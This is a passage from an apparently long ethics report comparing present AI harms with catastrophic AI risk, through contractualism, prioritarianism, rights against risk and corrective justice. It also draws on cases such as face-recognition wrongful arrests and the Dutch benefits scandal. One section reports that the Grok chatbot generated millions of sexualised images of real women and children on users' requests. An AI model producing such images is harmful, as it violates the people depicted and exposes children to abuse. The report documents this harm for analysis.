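The same restriction can support funding global health charities over work to prevent extinction. Moreno considers a philanthropist who must choose between malaria nets and research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If nets save a life for every $4,000 spent and cost, say, $5 each, one net lowers somebody's risk of death by about 1 in 800. On the assumptions in the table, that person's claim is 125 times as strong as anyone's claim to $1 billion of alignment research. A contractualist can therefore favour the nets without denying that future people matter.

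But comparing people one at a time also counts against the nets. A patient who will certainly die without a $1 million treatment has a claim 800 times as strong as that of anyone who would sleep under a net. The same $1 million would buy 200,000 nets and save 250 lives. To choose the nets, a contractualist has to let the smaller claims add up, which partial aggregation allows if a 1-in-800 risk is large enough to count.

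The medical software programme has the same difficulty. Preventing 200 deaths lowers each American's risk by only about 6 in ten million, hardly more than Arthur's research does. Ex ante, Curran's argument therefore gives almost no reason to prefer the software to the research. Ex post, it does give a reason, because patients fall ill separately and the software is almost certain to save somebody. The ex ante claims would be stronger if only a million seriously ill patients were at risk, since each patient's risk would then fall by 1 in 5,000.

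### Present harms spread over millions

Partial aggregation protects a man police have wrongly jailed and a family about to lose its home, because no number of slightly inconvenienced people can outweigh them. It offers less protection against harms that AI spreads thinly. Suppose a company trains an AI system on the private messages of 100 million people without asking, and each of them would pay $5 to prevent it, for a total loss of $500 million. If sparing ten men a wrongful prison sentence is worth $1 million each, or $10 million in total, then protecting the 100 million people's privacy has far more expected value. Partial aggregation still puts the ten men first, even if the company has a billion users.

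That seems right if each user loses only $5. But one person may suffer hundreds of small losses to different companies, and we can add those up because the same person bears them all. The messages might also help a government find and jail its critics. Those critics would have strong claims of their own, and everyone else would lose a freedom that the $5 loss does not include.

Small losses of privacy can even count for more against catastrophe than against a present injustice. Suppose the foundation could use its $5 million to protect the messages, free the ten men or fund the research. The research is again worth 50 cents to each American, or $170 million in total. Francis's rule then gives these results:

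- **The men or the messages:** free the men, because a $5 loss is too small to count against prison.
- **The messages or the research:** protect the messages. A $5 loss does count against a risk worth 50 cents, and $500 million is more than $170 million.
- **The research or the men:** fund the research. A risk of death counts against prison, and $170 million is more than $10 million.

Each option loses to one of the others. Francis acknowledges that partial aggregation produces such circles even without risk. If we apply the rule to all three options at once, the men's claims exclude the privacy claims and the research wins. If the men are then released, the trustees should protect the messages, though nothing about the messages or the research has changed.

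## Who bears present AI harms, and who would bear a catastrophe?

The comparison involving the ten wrongly imprisoned men did not depend on their race, age or income, but the people AI has harmed so far are not a random sample. In the cases with the best records, Black Americans, poor families and women make up far more than their share of those harmed. Some people think a catastrophe would be different because it would threaten everyone alike, while others say that only privileged people are in a position to worry about one.

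### Arrests after a false match

In June 2021, guards at a military base in Oklahoma detained Kimberlee Williams on arrest warrants from Maryland, a state she had never visited. A face-recognition search had wrongly matched her to a woman who was stealing from bank accounts there, according to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Williams spent six months in jail and lost her job. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent about as long in custody over thefts in North Dakota. In her lawsuit, described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, Lipps says she lost her home, car and belongings in the meantime.

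Few such cases are known. Yu and Wessler list 14 in the United States, most of them involving Black people. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project had counted at least 16 by September 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The real number is probably higher, because some police officers deliberately keep no record of using the software. The list of 14 also leaves out Kylese Perryman, who spent five days in jail and 30 days on home monitoring.

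It isn't clear how much the software is to blame. According to Lipps's lawsuit, police in a neighbouring city saw the same match and declined to seek charges. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Several studies have found more false matches for people of colour, but Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* points out that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups. It also notes that Robert Dillon, the man in its headline, is white. The article blames police bias and bad procedure. Even software that was equally accurate for everyone could lead to unequal arrests if officers checked some people's alibis less carefully than others'.

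Some people wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition have received settlements. Randal Quran Reid, a Black man whom Georgia police arrested on a Louisiana warrant, received $200,000, according to Biometric Update. Bloomington, Minnesota, agreed to pay Perryman and change its procedures, according to CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology*. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let another man's lawsuit against a detective proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

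### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 69,000 people have asked the Dutch government for compensation, and it has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. Each gets back the money that officials wrongly reclaimed, plus at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a government statement. The average payment is just over €40,000.

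That does not cover everyone's losses. About 19,000 parents have claimed more, for instance because they lost a house or a job, but only 3,300 of them had received it by March 2026, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. In September it warned that one of the bodies handling these claims was settling about 300 a month and needed to settle 675, Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports.

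Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld* reports that €11.7 billion was set aside for the whole operation, about €270,000 for each recognised victim. The trustees could use these figures as a rough guide to what sparing a family is worth. On the slow forecast of AI progress, research was the better use of their $5 million if sparing a family was worth less than $68,000. The average payment is below that threshold, but the state's cost per victim is far above it.

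Single parents, people on low incomes and families with a migrant background suffered most, as the government acknowledged in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2022), a set of answers to an opposition MP. The MP cited official statistics showing that 70% of the victims had a migrant background. Caribbean Dutch people were 32 times as likely to be victims as Dutch people without a migrant background. Two-thirds of the parents already owed more than they owned.

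AI played a smaller role than Brauner and Chan's description suggests. According to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the risk model scored applications for childcare and rent benefits every month from 2013 to 2019 and picked out those most likely to contain errors. The tax office then delayed payment until an official had checked the case. Officials made the decisions, and they applied the law so strictly that they could stop a family's benefit and demand money back over one missing document.

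Of the 74,288 people the model had selected, only 4,477 had been recognised as victims by September 2022. That is about a tenth of the 43,000 recognised today, though more of the people it selected may have been recognised since. The overlap may be small partly because the model also selected people who claimed only rent benefit. Officials found many victims in other ways, such as by investigating whole childminding agencies. But they sometimes used the model's scores in those investigations too, so the model may have had more influence than the overlap suggests.

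The model did discriminate against single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality by selecting them more often than others, and the data protection authority ruled in 2020 that its use of nationality was unlawful. But if the foundation had paid for better testing of the model, it could have helped only the families whom the model brought to officials' attention, while lawyers could have helped any of the affected families.

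### Sexual images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to check a sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. It found that 65% were sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*), which implies about three million in total. About 23,000 appeared to show children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a lower figure of at least 1.8 million, which covers only images of women.

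Neither figure is a count of victims, since users could make many pictures of the same person. The three million is an estimate and not a count of illegal images, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the people pictured were mainly women and girls, and mentions a Tennessee girl whose yearbook and school dance photographs abusers had used. A powerful job did not protect Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is also suing.

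Efforts to win redress for deepfake porn are at an early stage. Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, after 16 other plaintiffs had done so, according to The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk's AI Company Over Deepfake Porn*. No court has yet ruled on the two states' claims. The dispute is partly about who caused the harm. The company says users deliberately broke its rules, and the US Justice Department has argued that only the users are to blame. The states reply that the company left out safeguards that other developers had adopted.

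### Cases without a list of names

These victims are known because somebody sued, held an inquiry or counted them. The American health-care algorithm probably harmed far more people than false face-recognition matches have, but there is no list of the patients it made sicker.

All three cases also come mainly from rich countries with active courts and newspapers. Jecker and colleagues cite research suggesting that the risk of discrimination is particularly high outside the United States and Western Europe, because poorer countries often use algorithms built for richer ones. If so, some harms in poorer countries may be worse than the best-documented ones.

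### Who would suffer most in a catastrophe?

Jecker and colleagues mention a standard formula from the study of hazards, in which risk equals hazard × exposure × vulnerability. In an extinction, exposure and vulnerability are total for everyone. In a smaller disaster, they can differ a great deal between people. Suppose that terrorists use AI to design a virus. With invented figures for two countries:

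- **Rich country:** it closes schools and offices early, so 10% of people catch the virus. Hospitals save most of them and 1% of the infected die, or 100 people in every 100,000.
- **Poor country:** most people cannot afford to stay at home, so 30% catch it. Hospitals run out of oxygen and 4% of the infected die, or 1,200 in every 100,000.

The same virus is twelve times as deadly in the poor country. If AI instead destroyed most paid work, people without savings or unemployment insurance would be in the most trouble. If a small group used AI to seize power, the people the group already disliked would probably suffer first.

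Some disasters would harm the rich first. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed thought information, finance and national security were the most vulnerable sectors. If a cyberattack closed the banks, a farmer who sells her crops for cash might hardly notice until she could no longer buy fertiliser.

Even in an extinction, younger people would lose more years of life than older people. The table shows roughly how many years people of different ages would lose in a country where life expectancy is about 80.

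| Age in 2026 | Catastrophe in 2027 | Catastrophe in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 years | 48 years |
| 40 | 41 years | 20 years |
| 70 | 15 years | 3 years, if still alive |

If the catastrophe comes in 2027, a child loses almost five times as much as a 70-year-old. If it comes in 2050, most of today's 70-year-olds will already have died of other causes, and the loss will fall almost entirely on younger people, including many not yet born.

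Counting expected years of life lost makes extinction appear less harmful to people in poor countries. A baby born where life expectancy is 55 would lose fewer years than one born where it is 80, but only because poverty and disease would have shortened the first baby's life anyway.

### A worry of the privileged?

Jecker and colleagues argue that the people who speak for humanity's long-term future do not represent humanity. They quote a 2022 *Time* article that described the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a degree, living in North America or Europe. They add that men made up nearly three-quarters of the American science and technology workforce in 2021, and white people close to two-thirds. Men were much more overrepresented than white people, who were about 60% of the population.

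These figures describe a movement and an industry, but many other people worry about catastrophe too. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median estimated chance of extinction was three times as high in China as in the United States, though China is much poorer. These national medians cannot show whether rich people, men or white people worry more than others in the same country.

The critics have stronger evidence about priorities. When Coleman and colleagues had Americans rank extinction against other issues, it came well below health care and poverty. So it may be unusual to put catastrophe first, even if worrying about it is common. The ranking covered extinction from any cause, however, and people who learn that AI might kill them within a few years could answer differently.

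Jecker and colleagues also object that a calculation of total benefit leaves out a person's ties to family and community, which are the starting point for many moral traditions outside the West. This is a good reason not to treat the calculation as neutral, but it does not justify worrying less about extinction, which would destroy every family and community.

People in African and South American countries were also missing from the discussion of present harms. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of guidelines on AI ethics in general. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, and none came from African or South American countries.

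The people who worry about a danger are not necessarily the ones it threatens most. A programmer in California may have more time to think about engineered viruses than a market trader in Lagos, but the trader is in more danger if one escapes.

### Bearing, creating, profiting and deciding

Even if everyone ran the same risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, they would not have played the same part in causing it. The two kinds of harm compare as follows:

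| | Present harms | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | In these cases, disproportionately Black people, poor and migrant families, and women and girls | Everyone, in an extinction; often the least protected, in smaller disasters |
| Who creates it | Police, officials and users, as well as developers | Mainly the few companies building the most advanced AI, and governments that allow it |
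| Who profits | Firms that sell the tools, and agencies that save time or money | The same few companies and their investors, and people who use their products |
| Who has a say | Voters and legislators, but rarely the victims | Company leaders and a few governments |

The Delphi study found that the people most vulnerable to AI risks are not the ones most responsible for addressing them. This finding applies both to present harms and to a possible catastrophe.

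In January 2026 xAI limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. Virginia alleges that subscribers could still make sexual images of real people, and that the company therefore earned money from the harm (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*). The company denies liability. With a catastrophe, the profits would come before the harm. Suppose an investor stands to make $1 billion from advanced AI and a street vendor $1,000, and both run a 1% risk of dying from it. The investor has a million times as much to gain for the same risk.

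In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they think companies are comfortable talking about superintelligence because their profits are safe if it stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Talk of discrimination or manipulation, by contrast, threatens the products they sell today. This explanation is plausible for vague warnings and research grants. But the pause that Lifland and colleagues call for would cost the companies a great deal, so it can hardly be a convenient distraction.

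Many people harmed by AI today had no say in how it was used. Grok undressed women in images without their consent, and suspects cannot choose whether police run their photographs through a database. People without Dutch nationality, whom the Dutch model selected too often, cannot vote in parliamentary elections. Still, communities can sometimes block a harmful use of AI. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using face recognition, and Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. But a city or country cannot protect its people from extinction by banning a system that a company is building elsewhere.

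Money can also buy access to legislators. Loi and colleagues report that a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about catastrophe had good access to a legislator, but not that they changed any law. The companies they want to restrain have far more money to spend on access.

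### People who have gained little from AI

Someone who has never used AI and owns no shares in AI companies might have a special complaint against being exposed to the risk of an AI disaster. Frick justifies a risk by telling each person that taking it was in their own interest. In Jones's model, even cautious people would accept a small risk of extinction in return for much faster economic growth. Frick's justification wouldn't work for a person who got none of that growth, because she would have no reason to accept any risk.

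One reply is that people who have gained little so far may gain a lot later. A farmer who never uses a chatbot could benefit more from a malaria vaccine that AI helped to design than a programmer does from writing code faster. The cautious people Jones describes would accept a far larger risk if AI also halved death rates. But such benefits would justify the risk to the farmer only if she could expect to receive the new medicines, and a company that makes no plans to supply them cannot cite them to justify that risk.

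Another reply is that we all put strangers at risk without their consent. In Curran's example, we allow planes to fly over a lone islander who gains nothing from them. That seems acceptable because her risk is tiny and she probably benefits from many other practices that put a small risk on somebody else. But on Ord's figures, the risk of dying from AI is about 0.6% over ten years, the same as in 58,000 car trips, and a person who does not build or use AI imposes no such risk on anyone in return.

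Paying people to accept the risk would be a bad solution. An American might demand $100,000 to accept a 1% risk of death, and a poor farmer might settle for $1,000 because she needs the money more. A company that compensated everyone on these terms would pay the farmer a hundredth of what it paid the American for the same risk.

People who use AI every day can also object, since using a chatbot does not mean agreeing to a risk of extinction. Their complaint is weaker only to the extent that they have benefited from AI. Kimberlee Williams could make the same kind of complaint about face recognition if it has not made her safer.

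The Dutch parents could claim compensation after they were harmed, though some are still waiting for part of it. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so anyone who objects to the risk has to do so beforehand. But most people live in countries where no company is building the most advanced AI, and those countries' courts and parliaments have little power over the companies building it elsewhere.

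## Do the worst off, rights-holders and the already wronged come first?

Many of the Dutch parents were poor before the tax office accused them of fraud. The accusations violated their rights, and the state now owes them compensation. An expected value calculation includes how much each family lost, but not how badly off the family already was, who caused the loss or who has to repair it.

### Priority to the worst off

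The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives a formula for the prioritarian view that benefits matter more to the worse off, in which w is a person's well-being over a whole life:

- Utilitarian value: w₁ + w₂ + …
- Prioritarian value: f(w₁) + f(w₂) + …

The function f always rises, so more well-being is always better. But f is concave: it flattens out as well-being increases, so an extra unit adds less if it goes to someone who already has a lot. If f is the square root, raising a person's well-being from 9 to 16 adds 1 to the total, while raising it from 100 to 107 adds about a third as much.

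Suppose an automated benefits system is about to lower one person's well-being from 16 to 9. Other people have a well-being of 100, but each faces a 1% risk of a disaster that would lower it to 25. We can either protect the first person or remove the risk for some of the others. Prioritarians can treat the risk in two ways. The ex post method applies f to each person's well-being in each possible outcome, then averages the results. The ex ante method applies f to each person's expected well-being.

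| Method | Loss to the person at 16 | Loss from each 1% risk | People needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 16 − 9 = 7 | 1% × (100 − 25) = 0.75 | 9.3 |
| Ex post prioritarian | √16 − √9 = 1 | 1% × (√100 − √25) = 0.05 | 20 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | √16 − √9 = 1 | √100 − √99.25 ≈ 0.0376 | 26.6 |

A utilitarian should remove the risk if that protects at least 10 people, and an ex ante prioritarian if it protects at least 27. On the ex post method, the two options tie at 20 people, and removing the risk is better from 21. Giving priority to the worst off therefore changes how many people it takes to outweigh the other harm, but enough people can still outweigh it. Under leximin, a stricter rule that gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off, no number of people falling to 25 could outweigh one person falling to 9.

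The rate depends heavily on the choice of f. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Thomas Nagel, with numbers from Derek Parfit, in which a family has one healthy child and one sick child. If they move to the city, where the sick child can get treatment, the healthy child's well-being will be 20 and the sick child's 10. In the suburbs, the levels will be 25 and 9. A utilitarian would choose the suburbs, where the total is 34 rather than 30. So would a prioritarian who uses the square root, which gives totals of 8 for the suburbs and 7.6 for the city. Someone who thinks the family should move to the city needs a function that flattens faster, such as −1/w, under which the city is only slightly better. Using −1/w also raises the break-even numbers in the benefits-system example to 162 people ex post and 643 ex ante.

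This could change the trustees' decision. By expected value, their $5 million was worth $170 million if spent on research and $50 million if spent on the families. Suppose the families are about as badly off as the person at 16, and the people the research would protect are at 100. The square root makes the families' losses count two or three times as much, which raises the $50 million to at most about $150 million, so the research still comes first. With −1/w, the families' losses count more than ten times as much, so the families come first.

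But a catastrophe would also create some of the worst-off people. Prioritarians usually consider well-being over a whole life, so a child who dies at five counts as badly off even if her parents were rich. If each year of life adds 1.25 units of well-being, someone who lives to 80 gets 100, someone who dies at 20 gets 25, and the child gets 6.25, which is less than the victim of the benefits system gets. If the people facing the 1% risk are five-year-olds, just 14 of them would be enough to outweigh the present harm under the ex post method.

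In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, Adler (2025) uses a simulation based on the American population to show how large this effect can be. He asks how much each person should be willing to pay for a policy that lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 on average. If the youngest group gets the whole benefit, a utilitarian would pay up to $72, and an ex post prioritarian who gives strong priority to the worse off would pay up to $223. If the oldest group gets it instead, the figures are $27 and $20, and if the poorest group does, they are $36 and $118. Giving priority to the worst off therefore strengthens the case both for helping poor families today and for preventing a disaster that would kill children.

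Adler prefers the ex post method. Suppose we can give two people 50 units each, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 80 and which gets 20. On the ex ante method, the options are equally good because each person can expect 50 either way. But we know the coin toss will leave one person badly off, and an adviser who knew how it would land would recommend the equal split either way. *Assessing risky social situations* makes a similar objection about climate change. If everyone has a chance of gaining as well as losing, climate change can count as harmless on an ex ante view even when it is predicted to end in catastrophe.

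The ex post method also has a drawback. If the equal split gave each person only 49, both would have better prospects with the coin toss, but the method would still rule out the toss. People who would all choose to take a risk for AI's benefits could object that the method overrides their own judgement of what is good for them.

Under both methods, it makes no difference whether people would die together or separately. Adler also considers a third method, which scores an outcome by the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as that outcome. In his example, two people each have a 50% chance of dying. The score is 85 if they will live or die together, 83 if their risks are independent, and 81 if exactly one of them will die. This method would make a risk of extinction slightly less bad than the same risk to each person separately, because extinction leaves no survivors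 who are better off than the dead. That seems a poor reason to worry less about extinction, and Adler rejects the method on other grounds.

### A right not to be put at risk

People can combine prioritarianism, which ranks outcomes, with constraints on how they may bring those outcomes about. A constraint forbids treating someone in a certain way even if doing so would have better results. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with that patient's organs. Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits, and bases this on the value of autonomy.

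Constraints apply to whoever would do the harm. The tax office must not falsely accuse families to free up money for safety research, even if the research would save more lives than the accusations would ruin. But the foundation has accused nobody, and it violates no one's rights by funding research instead of lawyers. It might still think rights violations are especially bad and worth preventing, but that is a view about which outcomes are worse, not a constraint on its own conduct.

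A right against harm seems to imply a right against being put at risk. But every driver puts pedestrians at risk, so a right against all risk would forbid driving and almost everything else we do. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers two replies to this objection. The first is that only risks above some threshold violate the right, and the second is that people may sometimes override the right if they pay compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the objection may be fatal unless somebody can explain where the threshold lies. Under the second reply, a driver might owe something to every pedestrian she passed. Rowe points out in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* that many more actions would call for compensation if a risk were itself a harm.

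The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* objects that nobody has found a credible way to derive a risk threshold, and that setting one without considering the benefits is implausible. A limit of one in a million would treat an ambulance driver and a street racer alike. A company could also easily evade it by releasing 10,000 AI systems that each carried a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, for a total risk of about 1%.

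We may not need an exact threshold to judge AI, though. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 was far below the experts'. But if the risk is constant, that is still about a 1 in 2,000 risk per decade for every person alive, or about the risk of 5,000 car trips. A limit that let a few companies impose this much risk on everyone would be very loose. Someone who thinks the true risk is thousands of times smaller could accept a strict limit and still think AI doesn't violate it.

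Consent explains why a surgeon may take a 1% risk with a patient who agrees to the operation but not with one who refuses. An AI company cannot ask eight billion people for consent, and if each had a veto, a single refusal could stop almost any new technology. A vote in parliament is more practical, but it gives no say to people in other countries.

A third approach is to ask whether the people at risk get a fair share of the benefits. Drivers endanger one another, but each also gains the freedom to drive. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, similarly considers the rights of those who create risks as well as those who bear them. Richard Endörfer, in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Aaron James's example of ambulances. We let them break traffic rules, although this makes accidents more likely, because any of us might need one. Endörfer adds that an ambulance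 shouldn't run red lights to deliver medicine for a cold.

The fair-shares test seems the best of these, because it accounts for both the danger and its purpose without giving everyone a veto. People might have to accept a small risk from an AI system that is likely to cure their diseases, but not the same risk from one that makes advertisements.

### Can a company wrong people before anyone is hurt?

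Endörfer thinks it would be wrong to load five bullets into a six-chamber gun, aim it at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger once, even if the shooter fully compensated the stranger for any wound. It would surely also be wrong if the gun didn't fire. So a person can violate someone's rights by exposing them to a risk, even without injuring them.

By this reasoning, a company that builds dangerous AI can violate people's rights as soon as it runs a system that might escape its control. Whether it does depends on how large the risk is, given the available evidence, and on what the people at risk stand to gain. A developer that believes its system has a 10% chance of killing everyone cannot excuse itself by pointing out that sceptics disagree, because even if the sceptics are right, the developer was willing to take that chance with other people's lives.

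Developers often reply that a rival would build the system anyway. If so, stopping would do little to reduce the danger. That matters a great deal in an expected-value calculation but less under a moral constraint, since a guard may not shoot a prisoner merely because another guard would. A developer has a better defence if its own work makes the rival's system less dangerous, so that everyone's total risk falls. But it would need evidence for this, and the people at risk would have good reason to want that evidence checked independently.

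Ex post contractualism has the same trouble with shared risks here that it had in Curran's example of the ten patients. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable if it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it. By that test, a benefits system with a known error rate foreseeably ruins some families, but a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone does not foreseeably kill anyone. Endörfer allows contractualists to discount less certain harms by their probability, and each person could still have a strong objection to a 1% risk of death. But a contractualist who considered only foreseeable harms would ignore that risk of extinction.

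### The duty to repair

Corrective justice requires those who wrong others to repair the loss. If you break a neighbour's window, you can't give the price of the glass to a malaria charity instead, even though it would do more good there. The neighbour has a claim to your money that the charity lacks. In the same way, the Dutch state cannot refuse to pay the parents on the grounds that research on catastrophic risk would save more lives with the same billions.

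The duty falls on those responsible for the harm, including agencies and police forces that misuse an AI system, companies that deploy it, and developers who ignored a known danger. How to divide the cost between them is a question for liability law. A donor who neither built the system nor profited from it has no such duty. The foundation therefore does not owe the families what the tax office owes them, though it may have excellent reasons to help.

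The duty also has limits. It ends once the wrongdoer has fully compensated the victim. Endörfer quotes Robert Nozick's definition of full compensation, which leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. A government might also be right to delay a payment to stop an imminent disaster, but it would still owe the money afterwards.

It is harder to say what we owe people when the risk was reasonable. Endörfer uses the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Ten million people live under flight paths and gain nothing from air travel. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so we can expect about ten victims. There are two ways to compensate them:

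- **In advance:** everyone under a flight path gets 50 cents, and the victims get nothing more.
- **Afterwards:** each victim gets $500,000, which we can assume makes up for the injury.

Both schemes cost about $5 million, and before anyone is hurt, each is worth 50 cents per person. An ex ante contractualist therefore has no reason to prefer the second, and would have to prefer the first if the advance payment rose to $1. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he has already received his money.

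One reply is that we would still owe Jeb help because he is badly hurt. Endörfer answers that if this help is worth as much as the $500,000, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, which is that it is less restrictive. If we owe him only emergency care, he ends up much worse off than he needs to be, though we could have paid him at little cost to anyone. Another reply is that people fear being injured without compensation, but a slightly larger payment in advance would make up for that fear.

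Endörfer's argument seems to apply to AI as well. Even if face recognition makes a city safer, giving every resident a few cents does not settle what the police owe a man they wrongly jailed. He has a claim to compensation whether or not the police were right to use the software, and they should count such payments as part of the software's cost.

Some harms, most clearly death, cannot be compensated. If falling debris killed people instead of injuring them, Endörfer's ex post view would forbid the flights unless a ban led to more deaths or comparable harms. Medical software that occasionally kills a patient could pass this test if it saved more patients than it killed, but an AI system that occasionally kills someone and only saves other people time could not.

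Corrective justice cannot deal with extinction, which leaves nobody to pay or receive compensation, and it might also fail after a smaller disaster. At $10 million per life, compensation for a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, more than any AI company could pay. A promise to compensate people later therefore cannot make such a risk acceptable. People who could never repair a harm have even more reason not to risk it, but that reason rests on the rights of those put at risk rather than on a debt owed to them.

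### The same money in different hands

Suppose the tax office, an AI company and the foundation each have $5 million to spend. The tax office should pay the parents who are still waiting for the money it owes them. It may not treat that debt and safety research as two good causes to choose between, and in any ordinary year this holds no matter how many lives the research might save.

The AI company has to compensate the people its products have wrongfully injured and keep the danger from its next system within limits others could reasonably accept. Safety work on its own system is part of the second duty, so the company can't count it as a charitable gift or use it as an excuse for not paying victims. If it can't afford both, it should not build the system. Donating the money for malaria nets would satisfy neither duty, however many lives the nets saved.

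The foundation hasn't wronged or endangered anyone, so it is free to compare the two causes. Its trustees can give the families extra weight for being poor, and how much they give may determine which cause they choose. They should also ask whether a lawyer could make the tax office pay the families what it owes them, since $1 spent on legal help might then bring a family much more than $1.

A government is in all of these positions at once. It must repair the harm its own agencies have done and refuse to run systems that impose unacceptable risks. It must also protect its citizens from companies that would violate their rights, which can require regulating dangerous AI before anyone is hurt. It faces the same choice as the foundation over the rest of its budget, and a large enough reduction in the risk of catastrophe can outweigh even a strong priority for the worst off.

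## How have climate, public health and nuclear policy handled the same choice?

Governments were dividing limited money between present harms and possible disasters in climate, public health and nuclear policy long before AI, though none of these cases matches AI closely.

| Field | Harm happening now | Possible disaster | Rule or institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Floods, heat and drought | Extreme warming | UN funds and finance targets |
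| Infectious disease | Deaths from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria | A new pandemic | Treatment and preparedness budgets |
| Nuclear power | Air pollution from the fuels that replace it | A reactor meltdown | Safety goals based on calculated risk |
| Nuclear weapons | Cancer from tests and uranium mining | Nuclear war | A compensation law |

### The dismal theorem

Economic studies of climate change used to concentrate on the amounts of warming that scientists thought most likely. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that they might be leaving out the most important part. His "dismal theorem" runs roughly as follows:

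1. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of greenhouse gas will cause. Past observations tell us a lot about the middle of the range but little about the extremes.
2. This ignorance produces a fat tail, which means that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Even if the possible outcomes followed an ordinary bell curve, not knowing the width of the curve would fatten its tail.
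3. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. As their consumption approaches zero, its value rises without limit.
4. The value rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of an extra dollar to people in the future is therefore infinite, and we should give up almost anything today to provide it.

An example with invented probabilities shows why the shape of the tail matters. Suppose, as Weitzman does, that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.

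| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Slowly falling chance | Chance × value | Quickly falling chance | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |

If the chance of a disaster falls slowly as severity rises, each worse disaster adds ten times as much expected harm as the one before, and the total has no limit. If the chance falls quickly, we can ignore disasters beyond a certain severity.

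To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumes that consumption cannot fall below a certain floor. He bases the floor on something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. Nobody knows this value, and the answer may depend mostly on it. If it is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%, and an extra dollar in the worst case is worth a hundred times as much as with the 1% floor.

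Weitzman guessed that if countries tightened climate policy only gradually, there was a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain".

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, such as that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If it were, we should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of it hitting us had a million zeros after the decimal point. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much.

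The theorem also applies only if the tail is as fat as the one in the "slowly falling" column. Nordhaus looked for such a tail in the economic history of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of the cases, but even larger falls were too rare for the theorem to apply, unless people are more averse to risk than economists normally find.

Nordhaus also disputed Weitzman's temperature estimates. Weitzman had averaged the upper estimates from 22 studies, but combining independent studies should narrow the range, just as pooling surveys reduces the margin of error. He used 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause at most about 12°C of warming. With a firm upper limit like this, the expected loss is no longer infinite.

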